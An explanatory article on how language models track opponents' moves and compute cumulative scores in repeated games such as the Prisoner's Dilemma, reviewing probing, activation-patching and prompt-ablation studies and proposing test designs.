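# Tracked and computed state in language models playing repeated games

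## What it means to track, compute and use the state of a game

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and after each round each player sees what the other did. Economists and biologists have used such games for decades to study cooperation, since a player who remembers earlier rounds can reward or punish the other's behavior. In the last few years, researchers have also had large language models play them. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

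The *state* of a game is everything about its past that could matter for the next move, such as what the opponent just did, how often it has defected, and who is ahead. A player only has to remember some of these facts, but has to work out the others. A language model may remember the former without working out the latter. It may also do both without either affecting its move.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

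In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, used the standard payoffs, shown here with the player's points first and the opponent's second:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
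| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the game is played only once, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes how much a player gains by defecting, because defecting now can make the opponent less cooperative later. The size of this effect depends on the opponent's strategy. *Always defect* ignores past moves. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Experimenters often add an opponent that always cooperates and one that flips a coin to choose each move.

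Suppose that after every round there is a 70% chance of another, as Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their model. Cooperating forever with tit-for-tat then earns 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points on average, and defecting forever earns 5 + 0.7 × 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 7.3. Both averages are the same against grim trigger, but against an opponent that always cooperates, permanent defection earns about 16.7. The better choice therefore depends on the opponent's strategy, but a player who has only cooperated cannot tell tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation apart, because they behave identically until somebody defects.

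Here are five rounds against tit-for-tat.

| Round | Player | Opponent | Player's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 |

A reader can find the opponent's last move, cooperation, in one cell of the table, but has to combine several cells to work out the score, 16 to 11, or infer the opponent's strategy. To rule out grim trigger, for example, the reader has to notice that the player defected in round 3 and that the opponent was cooperating again by round 5.

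### How a language model plays

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next except the text in its context, which is all the input it receives for the current reply. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, an early study of such games, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) turned a payoff matrix into a few sentences of rules, added the rounds so far as text, and asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a single token naming its choice. After both players answered, the researchers added the result to the text and sent it all again, so a model could get information about its opponent's play only from this record. They did this for ten rounds at a time, across 144 games with two options per player.

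Akata and colleagues' best-known finding concerns GPT-4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated ever after, GPT-4 never cooperated again. This looks like grim trigger, but it isn't clear evidence of a grudge, because the prompt still included the first defection in every round. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect only once, it defected in every round, which is more profitable against such an opponent. When they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round 3. One could not tell from the moves alone whether GPT-4 had missed the opponent's pattern or had recognized and exploited it.

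Later models adapt better. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, language models played a tournament against 240 classical strategies. They matched or beat the best of them and responded within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy. But a player could probably adapt to such a switch by watching recent moves, without knowing the score.

To learn more than a model's moves reveal, researchers examine its *activations*, the vectors of numbers that represent each token in the prompt. The model revises these vectors layer by layer. At every layer, a mechanism called attention lets the vector for one token draw on the vectors for earlier tokens. The model computes its next token from the vector at the end of the prompt, so a past move can affect the choice only if information about it reaches that position.

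Attention is very good at looking up past tokens, but Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that keeping a state up to date is a different kind of operation. The state after round *t* is s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where f combines the old state s_{t−1} with the new event x_t. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, activations flow only from shallower layers to deeper ones. Each update that needs the previous one must therefore happen in a deeper layer, so the number of layers limits how many of these updates the model can make in sequence.

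However, as Mozer and colleagues also describe, some chains of updates collapse into one function of all the events together, s_t = g(s_0, x_1, …, x_t), so the model doesn't need to go through them in order. A running score looks like one of these, since payoffs can be added in any order. Nothing in the architecture therefore prevents a model from computing the score of a short game in a single pass. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models do this.

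### Two meanings of "without explicit history"

The claim to test is that a language model playing a repeated game retains its opponent's recent moves without explicit history but does not compute cumulative scores. *Explicit history* means a list of past rounds written into the prompt for the current decision, as in Akata's games. Without this list, two quite different situations are possible.

In one case, nobody restates the past rounds, but they remain earlier in the conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) writes the context at turn *t* as C_t = (u_1, r_1, …, r_{t−1}, u_t), where the *u* are the user's messages and the *r* the model's replies. The model can still look up any move, but the events it needs are scattered among its own earlier replies instead of collected in a list.

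Şenol's experiments suggest that models struggle to work out a cumulative state from a transcript. In these experiments, which are not games, a user spends 100 turns reporting changes to, say, a budget or a warehouse's stock, and asking questions whose answers depend on everything so far. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although Şenol kept the difficulty of the questions constant. Accuracy stayed 0.52 to 0.59 higher when a correct summary of the current state, C_t = (s_{t−1}, u_t), replaced the transcript. The summary also made the context much shorter and removed the model's earlier mistakes from it, so a failure to combine events may not explain the whole gap.

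In the other situation, the context no longer contains the past rounds. The first half of the claim, taken literally, is then close to impossible, because the model has nowhere to read the moves from. It could at most infer them from what is left, which can be surprisingly informative. Suppose that after the five rounds above, a prompt gives only the player's own moves and its total of 16. The player cooperated three times and defected twice, so it can only have reached 16 if the opponent defected exactly once, in a round when the player cooperated. A model that can do this arithmetic can therefore work out the opponent's defection count from a prompt that contains none of the opponent's moves.

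In the 2026 workshop paper *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four OpenAI and Google models play twenty rounds against an opponent that always defected. At round 14, they removed the opponent's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged as a control. Cooperation fell by 5.1 percentage points after they removed the defections, which they interpreted as a retaliatory habit that outlasts its evidence. But it also fell by 5.4 points in the control games, and the shortened records still showed the opponent defecting in every round. This is weak evidence for any memory beyond the text, and Monoli and colleagues conclude that retaliation depends purely on the tokens in the context.

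Many experiments mix the two situations without saying so. Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran games of thirty rounds, but their prompt lists only the latest ten. If the model defected against grim trigger in round 2, the prompt in round 13 no longer shows that defection, but grim trigger keeps defecting in response and can look exactly like always defect. A wrong answer about the opponent at that point isn't a failure of reasoning. How the history is encoded therefore affects what the model can infer, and *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) varies it in repeated games about choosing routes.

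### Tracked, computed, used

*Tracked state* is a past event, such as the opponent's cooperation in round 5, that a researcher can recover from the model's answers or activations. The researcher can ask the model what the opponent did, or train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the move from the activations without changing the model.

*Computed state* is a quantity that can only be found by combining several past events. Examples are the score of 16 to 11, a count of defections, and a judgement that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat. Grim trigger's condition, whether the other player has ever defected, is a borderline case because a single defection settles it, but ruling one out requires checking every round.

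Whether a quantity counts as computed depends on both the quantity and the prompt. If the prompt contains "your total is 16", a model that answers "16" has looked up the total without computing it.

Information is *used* if changing it, with all else held fixed, changes the model's action. To test whether a model uses the opponent's last move, one could change the opponent's round 5 move from "cooperate" to "defect" and see whether the model's round 6 choice changes. But this edit also cuts the model's points for round 5 from 5 to 1 and its total from 16 to 12, so any change in its choice might be due to the score. Researchers can instead change the information inside the model, by replacing activations or adding to them.

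A cruder check requires no editing. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) groups the prompts a model received during play and reports the share of groups in which the model always chose the same action. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, this share was 0.24 to 0.28 for a Qwen model and 0.60 to 0.64 for a Mistral model. Within such a group, the model is not using the state of the game to choose its action, even if it could describe the state well. The share also depends on the prompt's wording, so any conclusion about whether a model uses the state applies only to the prompt tested. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, an OLMo model scored 1.00 with the final prompt and between 0.00 and 0.37 with an earlier one, while the Mistral model scored higher with the earlier one.

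*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) shows the difference between computing a quantity and using it, in tests of GPT-5.4 on repeated hide-and-seek. Each player picks one of two options, and the seeker scores if the picks match, while the hider scores if they differ. The opponents were programs that form beliefs about what the player will do next, so the experimenters knew exactly what those beliefs were. From the history alone, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions. Giving it the opponent's current belief raised that to 96.3%, so it could use the belief but did not reliably work it out for itself. The comparison covers only six matches. In a larger set of 24, asking GPT-5.4 to write down the opponent's belief before forecasting the next move brought no reliable gain.

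### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to test the whole claim in a repeated game. Such a study would need to compare recent moves with running scores in the same model, with and without the list of past rounds, and check what the model's actions depend on. The evidence comes from experiments on parts of the claim.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) come closest to a behavioural test in *Nicer Than Humans*, where they questioned models about a Prisoner's Dilemma in progress. An early version of their prompt listed the rounds but not the totals, and with it Llama 2 did much worse on questions about how often each player had made a given move and how many points each had. Its answers were nearly perfect once they added the totals to the prompt. This fits the second half of the claim but doesn't test the first, because the prompt always listed the rounds.

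The closest work on activations is *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), again with the full history in the prompt. They found that the opponent's first and latest moves were easiest to recover from activations, and that conclusions combining several steps of inference were harder to recover. Reading activations requires access to a model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The history was also nearly always in the prompt. The findings may not carry over to larger models or other prompts.

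The distinction matters when predicting what a model will do from its answers or activations. Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which recognised the coin-flipping opponent only 26% of the time when choosing among five opponents. It still put a probability of 0.87 on defecting, the best action against that opponent, because it tends to defect when unsure. Someone who saw only its moves would wrongly conclude that it had usually recognised the opponent.

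Sobotka and colleagues decoded their models' activations to estimate how the opponent plays. They calculated that acting on this estimate would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games, so an evaluator who relied on the activations would have expected better play than the models delivered. The models' stated beliefs were mostly less accurate than the decoded ones, so an evaluator who relied on the stated beliefs would have underrated what the activations contained.

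## Choosing the game and the quantities to test

To find out what a model computes, a researcher needs a history in which the quantities of interest don't all follow from one simple fact. If both players have cooperated in every round, that fact determines the opponent's last move, its cooperation count and the score, so a model that tracks only that fact will answer every question correctly. The ten rounds below are more useful. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the payoffs are again standard.

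| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | C | C | D | C | D | D | C | D | C | C |
| Opponent | C | D | D | C | C | D | C | D | D | C |
| Player's points | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Opponent's points | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The player ends with 20 points and the opponent with 25. The opponent cooperated five times and the player six.

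### What each quantity demands

| Quantity | Answer here | What a player has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last move | Cooperate | Look up one cell |
| Whether the opponent ever defected | Yes | Search every round for one case |
| Opponent's cooperations | 5 | Count |
| Player's score | 20 | Turn pairs of moves into payoffs and add them |
| Whether the player's defections are odd or even in number | Even | Follow a value that toggles |
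| Opponent's strategy | Probably random | Check a rule against every round |

The rules that programmed opponents follow make the same demands. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 13 of these opponents. Tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's last move, and grim trigger depends on whether a defection has ever occurred. *Soft majority* cooperates if the other player has cooperated more than half the time, so it needs a count, or at least a proportion. It would cooperate in round 11 with the player above, who cooperated in six of ten rounds.

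*Pavlov* cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and defects otherwise. Anyone with the full record can predict its next move from the last round alone. If the record contains only the player's own moves, the prediction depends on the earlier rounds too. Pavlov switches its move each time the player defects and repeats it each time the player cooperates, so if Pavlov starts by cooperating, it defects exactly when the player has defected an odd number of times so far.

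Working out the opponent's strategy is a different kind of task because it involves comparing rules. In the game above, the opponent's opening cooperation rules out three of the 13 strategies, including always defect. Its defection in round 2, after mutual cooperation, rules out eight more, among them tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Pavlov and soft majority. That leaves random play and a strategy that always does the opposite of the other player's last move. Round 5 rules out the second, because the opponent cooperates after the other player has cooperated.

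Some histories are less informative. In the games Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied, the model mistook tit-for-tat for always defect more often as mutual defections accumulated.

A player can also do quite well without identifying the opponent's strategy. *Opponent Modeling and Value of Information in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares small networks that learn the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by trial and error. Small transformers that read the history did almost no better than a simpler network given only cooperation rates. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after every round, did much better, mostly against opponents that retaliate or adapt. These aren't language models, but the comparison suggests that experiments meant to test more than counting should include such opponents.

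### How attention could compute them

An attention head gives earlier tokens weights that sum to one and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. To look up the opponent's last move, a head can put nearly all its weight on that move's token. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a transformer of fixed size can in theory do this however long the context is.

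Checking whether the opponent ever defected is almost as easy. An attention head can attend to the opponent's defections so strongly that they take nearly all the weight whenever there are any. If there are none, the weight stays on a marker at the start of the text. The head's output then shows whether there was a defection, but barely differs between one defection and five.

An attention head has to spread its attention weight across the moves to count them. If it attends equally to the opponent's ten moves, and each cooperation contributes a 1 and each defection a 0, the output is 0.5. If it does the same with the player's payoffs, the output is 2.0. These are averages, and an average doesn't determine a total. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) illustrates this with the strings 10 and 1100. Without information about position, attention produces the same representation for both, because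 half the digits in each are ones. Similarly, if the ten rounds above happened twice in a row, the average payoff would still be 2.0 but the total would double to 40.

So the model also needs the number of rounds. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) describes one way to get it. If a head spreads its weight evenly over a start marker and the *i* positions after it, a count C comes out as C/(*i* + 1). Another head can use the start marker to compute 1/(*i* + 1). If each round is one position, then after 10 rounds the two heads would produce 20/11 and 1/11 for the player's points, and dividing the first by the second gives 20. To find which of two counts is larger, the model can skip the division, since both have the same denominator.

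Yehudai and colleagues describe another method, in which a head attends only to the tokens it has to count. Each of the opponent's five cooperations would then get a weight of 1/5, which a later part of the network would have to turn into 5. This gets harder for large counts, because 1/50 and 1/51 are much closer together than 1/5 and 1/6. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the network that inverts the weight must grow in proportion to the context length. They also show that counting becomes much harder when there are more kinds of token than dimensions in the model's vectors, but a game with two moves is far below that limit.

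The score takes an extra step if the prompt lists only moves. An earlier layer then has to bring together the two moves of each round, since the cost of an opponent's defection depends on what the player did. Over *T* rounds, with *p* defections by the player, *o* by the opponent and *m* rounds in which both defected, the player's score is

3*T* + 2*p* − 3*o* − *m*,

which is 30 + 8 − 15 − 3 = 20 in the example. The opponent's score is the same formula with *p* and *o* swapped. If one subtracts it, most of the terms cancel, and the player's lead is simply 5(*p* − *o*), or 5 × (4 − 5) = −5. Whoever has defected more often is ahead. A model can therefore say who is winning without adding up any payoffs, so this is a poor question for testing whether it knows the score.

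*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that one layer is enough to compute the toggle's state. Attention adds up the flips, and the feed-forward network then works out whether the sum is odd or even. This relies on attention heads that spread their weight across positions. According to a summary of earlier proofs in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), transformers whose heads each attend to a single position can't compute the toggle's state for inputs of every length.

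To test for tit-for-tat, one layer could place the player's previous move beside each of the opponent's moves, and a later head could search for a mismatch. Shuffling the rounds would leave the score at 20, but could create or remove evidence against tit-for-tat.

### What transformers can express, learn and do

These constructions show that a transformer with the right weights would get the right answer. Training may not find those weights, and a trained model may not carry out the computation on a particular prompt. People often quote a result about one of these three points as if it settled the other two.

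The best-known limit on what transformers can express comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), which proves that transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using threshold gates, which output whether at least (or at most) *k* of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can count and add up a list of numbers, so the limit doesn't rule out a running score. The limit also concerns inputs that grow without bound, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers might solve even the excluded problems when the input is short, as it is in a game of thirty rounds.

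Following five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is probably beyond this limit. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can do this for all lengths unless TC⁰ equals a larger class, NC¹. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) still assumes that this problem is hard. Even here, the depth a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the length. Thirty rounds require about five successive stages of combination, and large models have dozens of layers.

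Proofs like these show that a solution exists, but Mozer and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean a model can learn it. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on learning. It trained small transformers to keep a running result over sequences of 100 operations. One model, which did addition on an eight-hour clock, got the exact state right 99.26% of the time. Another had to follow four objects through rearrangements, with twelve possible states. It identified the correct group of four states 99.96% of the time, but the exact state only 24.98% of the time, about what guessing within the group would give.

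This second model had learned what can be worked out from how often each operation occurred, ignoring the order. That is encouraging for scores and counts, which don't depend on order either, and less so for strategies. But Zhang and Li's models were trained to give an answer at every step, while general language models aren't trained to state the score after each round.

Pretrained models often count badly when they have to answer immediately. Yehudai and colleagues tested four models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on counting how often a token appeared in a sequence. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the sequences grew longer. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training data contained more code, mathematics or logic, did far better, though their errors also grew. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from twelve groups on counting records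 scattered through a passage of about 1,000 tokens. Without written reasoning, median accuracy was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Counting rounds in a tidy list is probably easier, but repeated games often last ten to twenty rounds.

A model that fails in this way may still have kept track of the events. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests counting and following objects through swaps. It finds that when models go wrong, the events can still be read from their activations, and the failure is in updating the state. This is consistent with models tracking moves but not computing scores, although neither task is a game.

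### How trained models track permutations

If a model learns to update a state, researchers can find out how it does so. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used a task like a shell game, in which somebody repeatedly rearranges three or five objects. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements each and trained language models to give the order of the objects after every step. In most experiments they started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model.

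Li and colleagues first worked out what they should expect to find inside the model if it used a given method:

- *Sequential.* The model applies one rearrangement per layer. The number of steps it has dealt with grows steadily with depth.
- *Parallel.* The model combines everything within a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. This is possible in theory for three objects, but probably not for five.
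- *Associative.* The model combines neighboring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on. The number of steps covered doubles with each layer, so 100 steps take about seven layers.
- *Parity-associative.* The model first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and gets the rest by the associative method.

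The associative method works because grouping doesn't affect the result. The same is true of addition, so a model could add up the player's payoffs in the ten-round game this way. The first layer would add the payoffs in pairs: 3 + 0 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4, 5 + 1 = 6, 3 + 1 = 4 and 0 + 3 = 3. The second layer would combine these sums into 7, 10 and 3, the third would produce 17 and 3, and the fourth would produce the total, 20.

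To see which method the models had learned, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer and used activation patching. For the patching, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and ran the model on the changed version, replacing its activations at a chosen layer, up to a chosen step, with those from the original run. If this restored the original answer, the model still used those activations at that layer.

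Every model they analyzed matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern closely, and they found no sign of the other two. Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different patterns. In the parity-associative models, some early attention heads attended almost exclusively to rearrangements that take an odd number of swaps. Both types were accurate on sequences up to roughly the training length, then got abruptly worse. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative ones. The parity-associative models tracked parity correctly on longer sequences than they did the full order.

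This is a reason to test coarse and exact quantities separately in games, because a model could get a simplified version of the state right, such as whether a count is odd or even, and still get the exact count wrong. It is also a reason to vary the number of rounds, since perfect performance at one length may not carry over to a slightly longer game.

It's less clear that ordinary language models use either method when they read about a game. Li and colleagues leave open whether these mechanisms operate in natural language. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that pretrained models gather the relevant events only once a question makes clear which information is needed.

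### Three ways to be fooled

A model may not have computed a quantity even if it gives the right answer or a probe recovers the quantity. In repeated games, there are three common reasons for this.

**Payoffs reveal moves.** If a researcher deletes the opponent's moves from the prompt to test whether the model can still report them, but leaves the payoffs in, a player who cooperated and got 0 points can tell that the opponent defected. With the standard payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the player's own move isn't needed, because each payoff belongs to a different pair of moves. The same is true of a game that Sobotka and colleagues used, with payoffs of 4.2, 4.4, 9.6 and 7.9. Their prompt includes the player's payoff for each round, and 7.9 means that both players chose action B.

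Totals also reveal moves, as in the five-round example. Given the player's moves and its total of 20, the opponent must have cooperated either four or five times. The opponent's total of 25 shows that it cooperated five times.

Summary statistics cause similar problems. Some of the history formats in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) list the opponent's cooperation rate and each player's average payoff. If the average is 2.0 and ten rounds are shown, a model can get the total with one multiplication. Some of the formats also print the cumulative payoff, so the model can copy the total without calculating it.

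**The round number predicts the score.** Scores rise as a game goes on. Suppose both players choose at random, and a researcher trains a probe to predict a player's score after each of rounds 1 to 30, with every round equally represented. The payoff in a single round has a mean of 2.25 and a variance of about 3.69, so after *t* rounds the score has a mean of 2.25*t* and a variance of 3.69*t*. The variance of *t* itself is about 74.9. Differences between rounds contribute 2.25² × 74.9 ≈ 379 to the variance of the score, and differences between games at the same round contribute 3.69 × 15.5 ≈ 57 on average. The round number alone therefore explains 379/436, or 87%, of the variance, so a probe could reach an R² of 0.87 on a model that represents the round number but not the score.

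Any running count is correlated with position in the text to some degree. Shan and colleagues could predict from a model's activations how many records it had passed, with an R² of 0.91 for Qwen3-8B. But this number can only increase through the passage, so position probably accounts for some of that result. They could identify the exact number from individual activations only 46% of the time. A researcher can avoid the problem by comparing games at the same round, or at least check how well the round number alone predicts the count.

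**Recent payoffs predict the score even at a fixed round**, because they are part of the total. If payoffs are independent between rounds, the last *k* payoffs explain *k*/*t* of the variance in the score after *t* rounds. The last three explain 60% at round 5 and 30% at round 10. A model that has only tracked recent events can therefore look as if it has partly computed the score, especially early in the game.

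Defection counts are an even better substitute for the score. Under random play, a player averages 4 points when the opponent cooperates and 0.5 when it defects. At a fixed round, the opponent's number of defections therefore explains 83% of the variance in the player's score, and the two players' defection counts together explain 98%. If the player defects four times and the opponent five times in ten rounds, the player's score must be between 19 and 23. With the standard payoffs, a probe for the score is therefore mostly a probe for counts. Changing the stakes from round to round, for example by doubling the payoffs in some rounds, would weaken this link. Researchers can also build pairs of histories that differ in the score but match on these other quantities.

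### When the score should affect the choice

In the ordinary game, a player has no reason to consider its current score when choosing a move, even if it knows the score exactly. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a typical prompt, with the instruction to maximize total score across all rounds. The player's next move can affect only the points it has yet to earn, so its past payoffs are *sunk*. The best move is the same whether the player has 20 points or 200, provided that the number of rounds left and its beliefs about the opponent are the same.

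A low score suggests that the opponent has defected often, but a player who can see the past moves learns nothing more from the score. If researchers change a model's internal representation of the score and its move stays the same, the model may be ignoring the score or may be playing well. To tell which, researchers need rules under which the best move depends on the score.

*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the player with more points wins. With the standard payoffs, the player who defects more often wins, so a player can guarantee at least a draw by always defecting, without keeping track of the score.

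A bonus for reaching a threshold works better, but not in the last round. Defecting in that round earns more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so it can only help the player reach the threshold. The bonus has to affect the player's choice in an earlier round, and the player has to be uncertain about the opponent.

Suppose that after the ten rounds above, a new opponent takes over for two final rounds, and the player keeps its 20 points. The new opponent is equally likely to be tit-for-tat or always defect. The player should defect in the last round against either opponent, so it only has to choose its first move. If it cooperates first, it gets 3 + 5 = 8 more points against tit-for-tat and 0 + 1 = 1 against always defect, an average of 4.5. If it defects first, it gets 5 + 1 = 6 or 1 + 1 = 2, an average of 4. Without a bonus, cooperating first is slightly better.

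Adding a bonus of 10 points for finishing with at least 22 makes the better first move depend on the player's current score. With 20 points, a player who defects first is certain to get the bonus, while one who cooperates first gets it only against tit-for-tat. Defecting first is then worth 14 points on average and cooperating first 9.5. With 19 points, either plan reaches 22 only against tit-for-tat, and with 21 points, either plan always does, so in both cases cooperating first is better again. A player therefore has to know its exact score to choose correctly. If the opponent is also new, earlier moves don't help predict what will happen next, so the score is the only part of the history that matters.

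A model could fail this test because it can't plan two rounds ahead, even if it knows the score. Researchers could make the planning easier by replacing the last two rounds with a single choice between 2 points for certain and a coin flip for 0 or 6. Without the bonus, the coin flip is better, with an average of 3 points. With the bonus, a player on 20 or 21 points should take the 2 points, and a player on any other score should still flip the coin.

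## Changing what the prompt supplies

Researchers can test whether a model lacks a quantity by writing that quantity into the prompt and checking whether the model plays better. They can also remove information to find out which parts of the history the model's choices depend on. Neither test requires access to the model's weights, so both work on closed models such as GPT-5.4.

Before round 11 of the ten-round game above, a researcher could give the model any of these.

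| Condition | What the prompt contains | What a player can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | A list of all ten rounds | Everything |
| Last three rounds | Rounds 8 to 10 | The opponent's last move, but not the score |
| Conversation | Ten results, spread over earlier messages | Everything, with more searching |
| History deleted | Only the rules | Nothing about this opponent |
| Totals only | "You have 20 points, your opponent has 25" | Who is ahead, but not the last move |
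| History and totals | The list and the totals | Everything, without adding up |

Comparing the model's choices with the full history in the prompt to its choices with the history deleted shows whether it uses the past at all. Comparing the full history to only the last three rounds shows whether anything before round 8 affects its choices. Even if the older rounds do, the model may not have combined them, since a single old defection could have changed its choice.

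Adding correct point totals to the full history gives the model no new information, because it could work them out from the history. If the model plays better with the totals, it can use them but wasn't reliably working them out itself. If it plays the same, it may already have been working them out, it may be unable to use them, or they may not matter, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where points already scored don't change the value of later ones.

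The choice between 2 certain points and a coin flip, described at the end of the last section, separates some of these cases. A player on 20 points should take the certain points, and a player on 19 should flip the coin. If a model gets both right only when the prompt contains its total, it can use the total but didn't compute it. If it gets them wrong even then, the test doesn't show whether it can add up a score. The experiments below use other games, and most of them are harder to interpret.

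### Shortening the history

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80. Copies of the same model played one of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for up to 500 rounds, and wrote out their reasoning before each choice. All seven models were open-weight. This table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma for four of them.

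| Rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.7 | 100 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |

Seeing a single past round greatly changed how the models played, so they do use the most recent round. Five of the seven cooperated almost all the time whether they saw one past round or more. Longer histories only added more rounds in which both players had cooperated, so this result doesn't show that the models ignored the older rounds.

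GPT-OSS-20B behaved very differently, but it wasn't unusual. Across the four games, Liu and colleagues found that cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. They suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, which then stays in the prompt for many rounds and provokes more retaliation.

Cooperation can collapse as the window of visible rounds grows even if players only check whether it contains a defection, without counting how many. Suppose that two players always cooperate if they see no defection, and each cooperates 70% of the time if they see at least one. After a defection, both have to cooperate for *k* rounds in a row before a window of *k* rounds contains no defections. The chance that they do this in the next *k* rounds is 0.49^*k*, which is 24% for two rounds, 2.8% for five and less than 0.1% for ten.

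Longer histories also make prompts longer, and length alone might confuse a model. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues used the Trust Game, another game in which cooperation is beneficial but leaves a player open to exploitation. They kept the window at 80 rounds and replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which everyone cooperated. When they left only the latest two rounds unaltered, cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested. It rose less when they kept more of the real history.

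This change would not have affected a model that used only the last two rounds, so something about the older rounds affects these models' choices. But the replacement altered the number of defections, the scores and the time since the last defection together. Shuffling the older rounds would be a useful further test because it leaves counts and scores unchanged, so a model that relied only on those should play the same.

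Another difficulty in comparing windows is that a model that defects more because of a long window also provokes more defections, so its prompt then records a different game. Liu and colleagues partly avoided this by pairing a player that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. In the Trust Game, the Llama-4-Scout player with the short window cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner. In a three-player game about contributing to a common pool, a GPT-OSS-20B player with the short window cooperated 33 points more often than its two partners with the long window.

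### Deleting moves partway through a game

In the experiment by Monoli and colleagues, the opponent always defected. Cooperation fell by about 5 percentage points after round 14 whether or not they deleted the defections from the history. In separate games where the models never saw any history, the cooperation rate stayed between 25% and 42%. Models that saw the history generally cooperated in the first round, but in the control games only 4% cooperated in the second, after seeing a single defection. This is good evidence that the models used the history, at least to notice that the opponent had defected.

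The games without history also show how noisy the deletion results are. These games had nothing to delete, so the deletion can't have affected them, but cooperation still fell by 6.0 points after round 14 in the games assigned to the deletion, compared with 0.7 in the control games. Among models that saw the history, it fell by 4.2 points after the deletion and by 10.0 in the control games. This gap of about 6 points is weak evidence that deleting the defections made these models more forgiving, because it is barely larger than the gap of about 5 that arose when there was nothing to delete. Each average comes from only 24 games.

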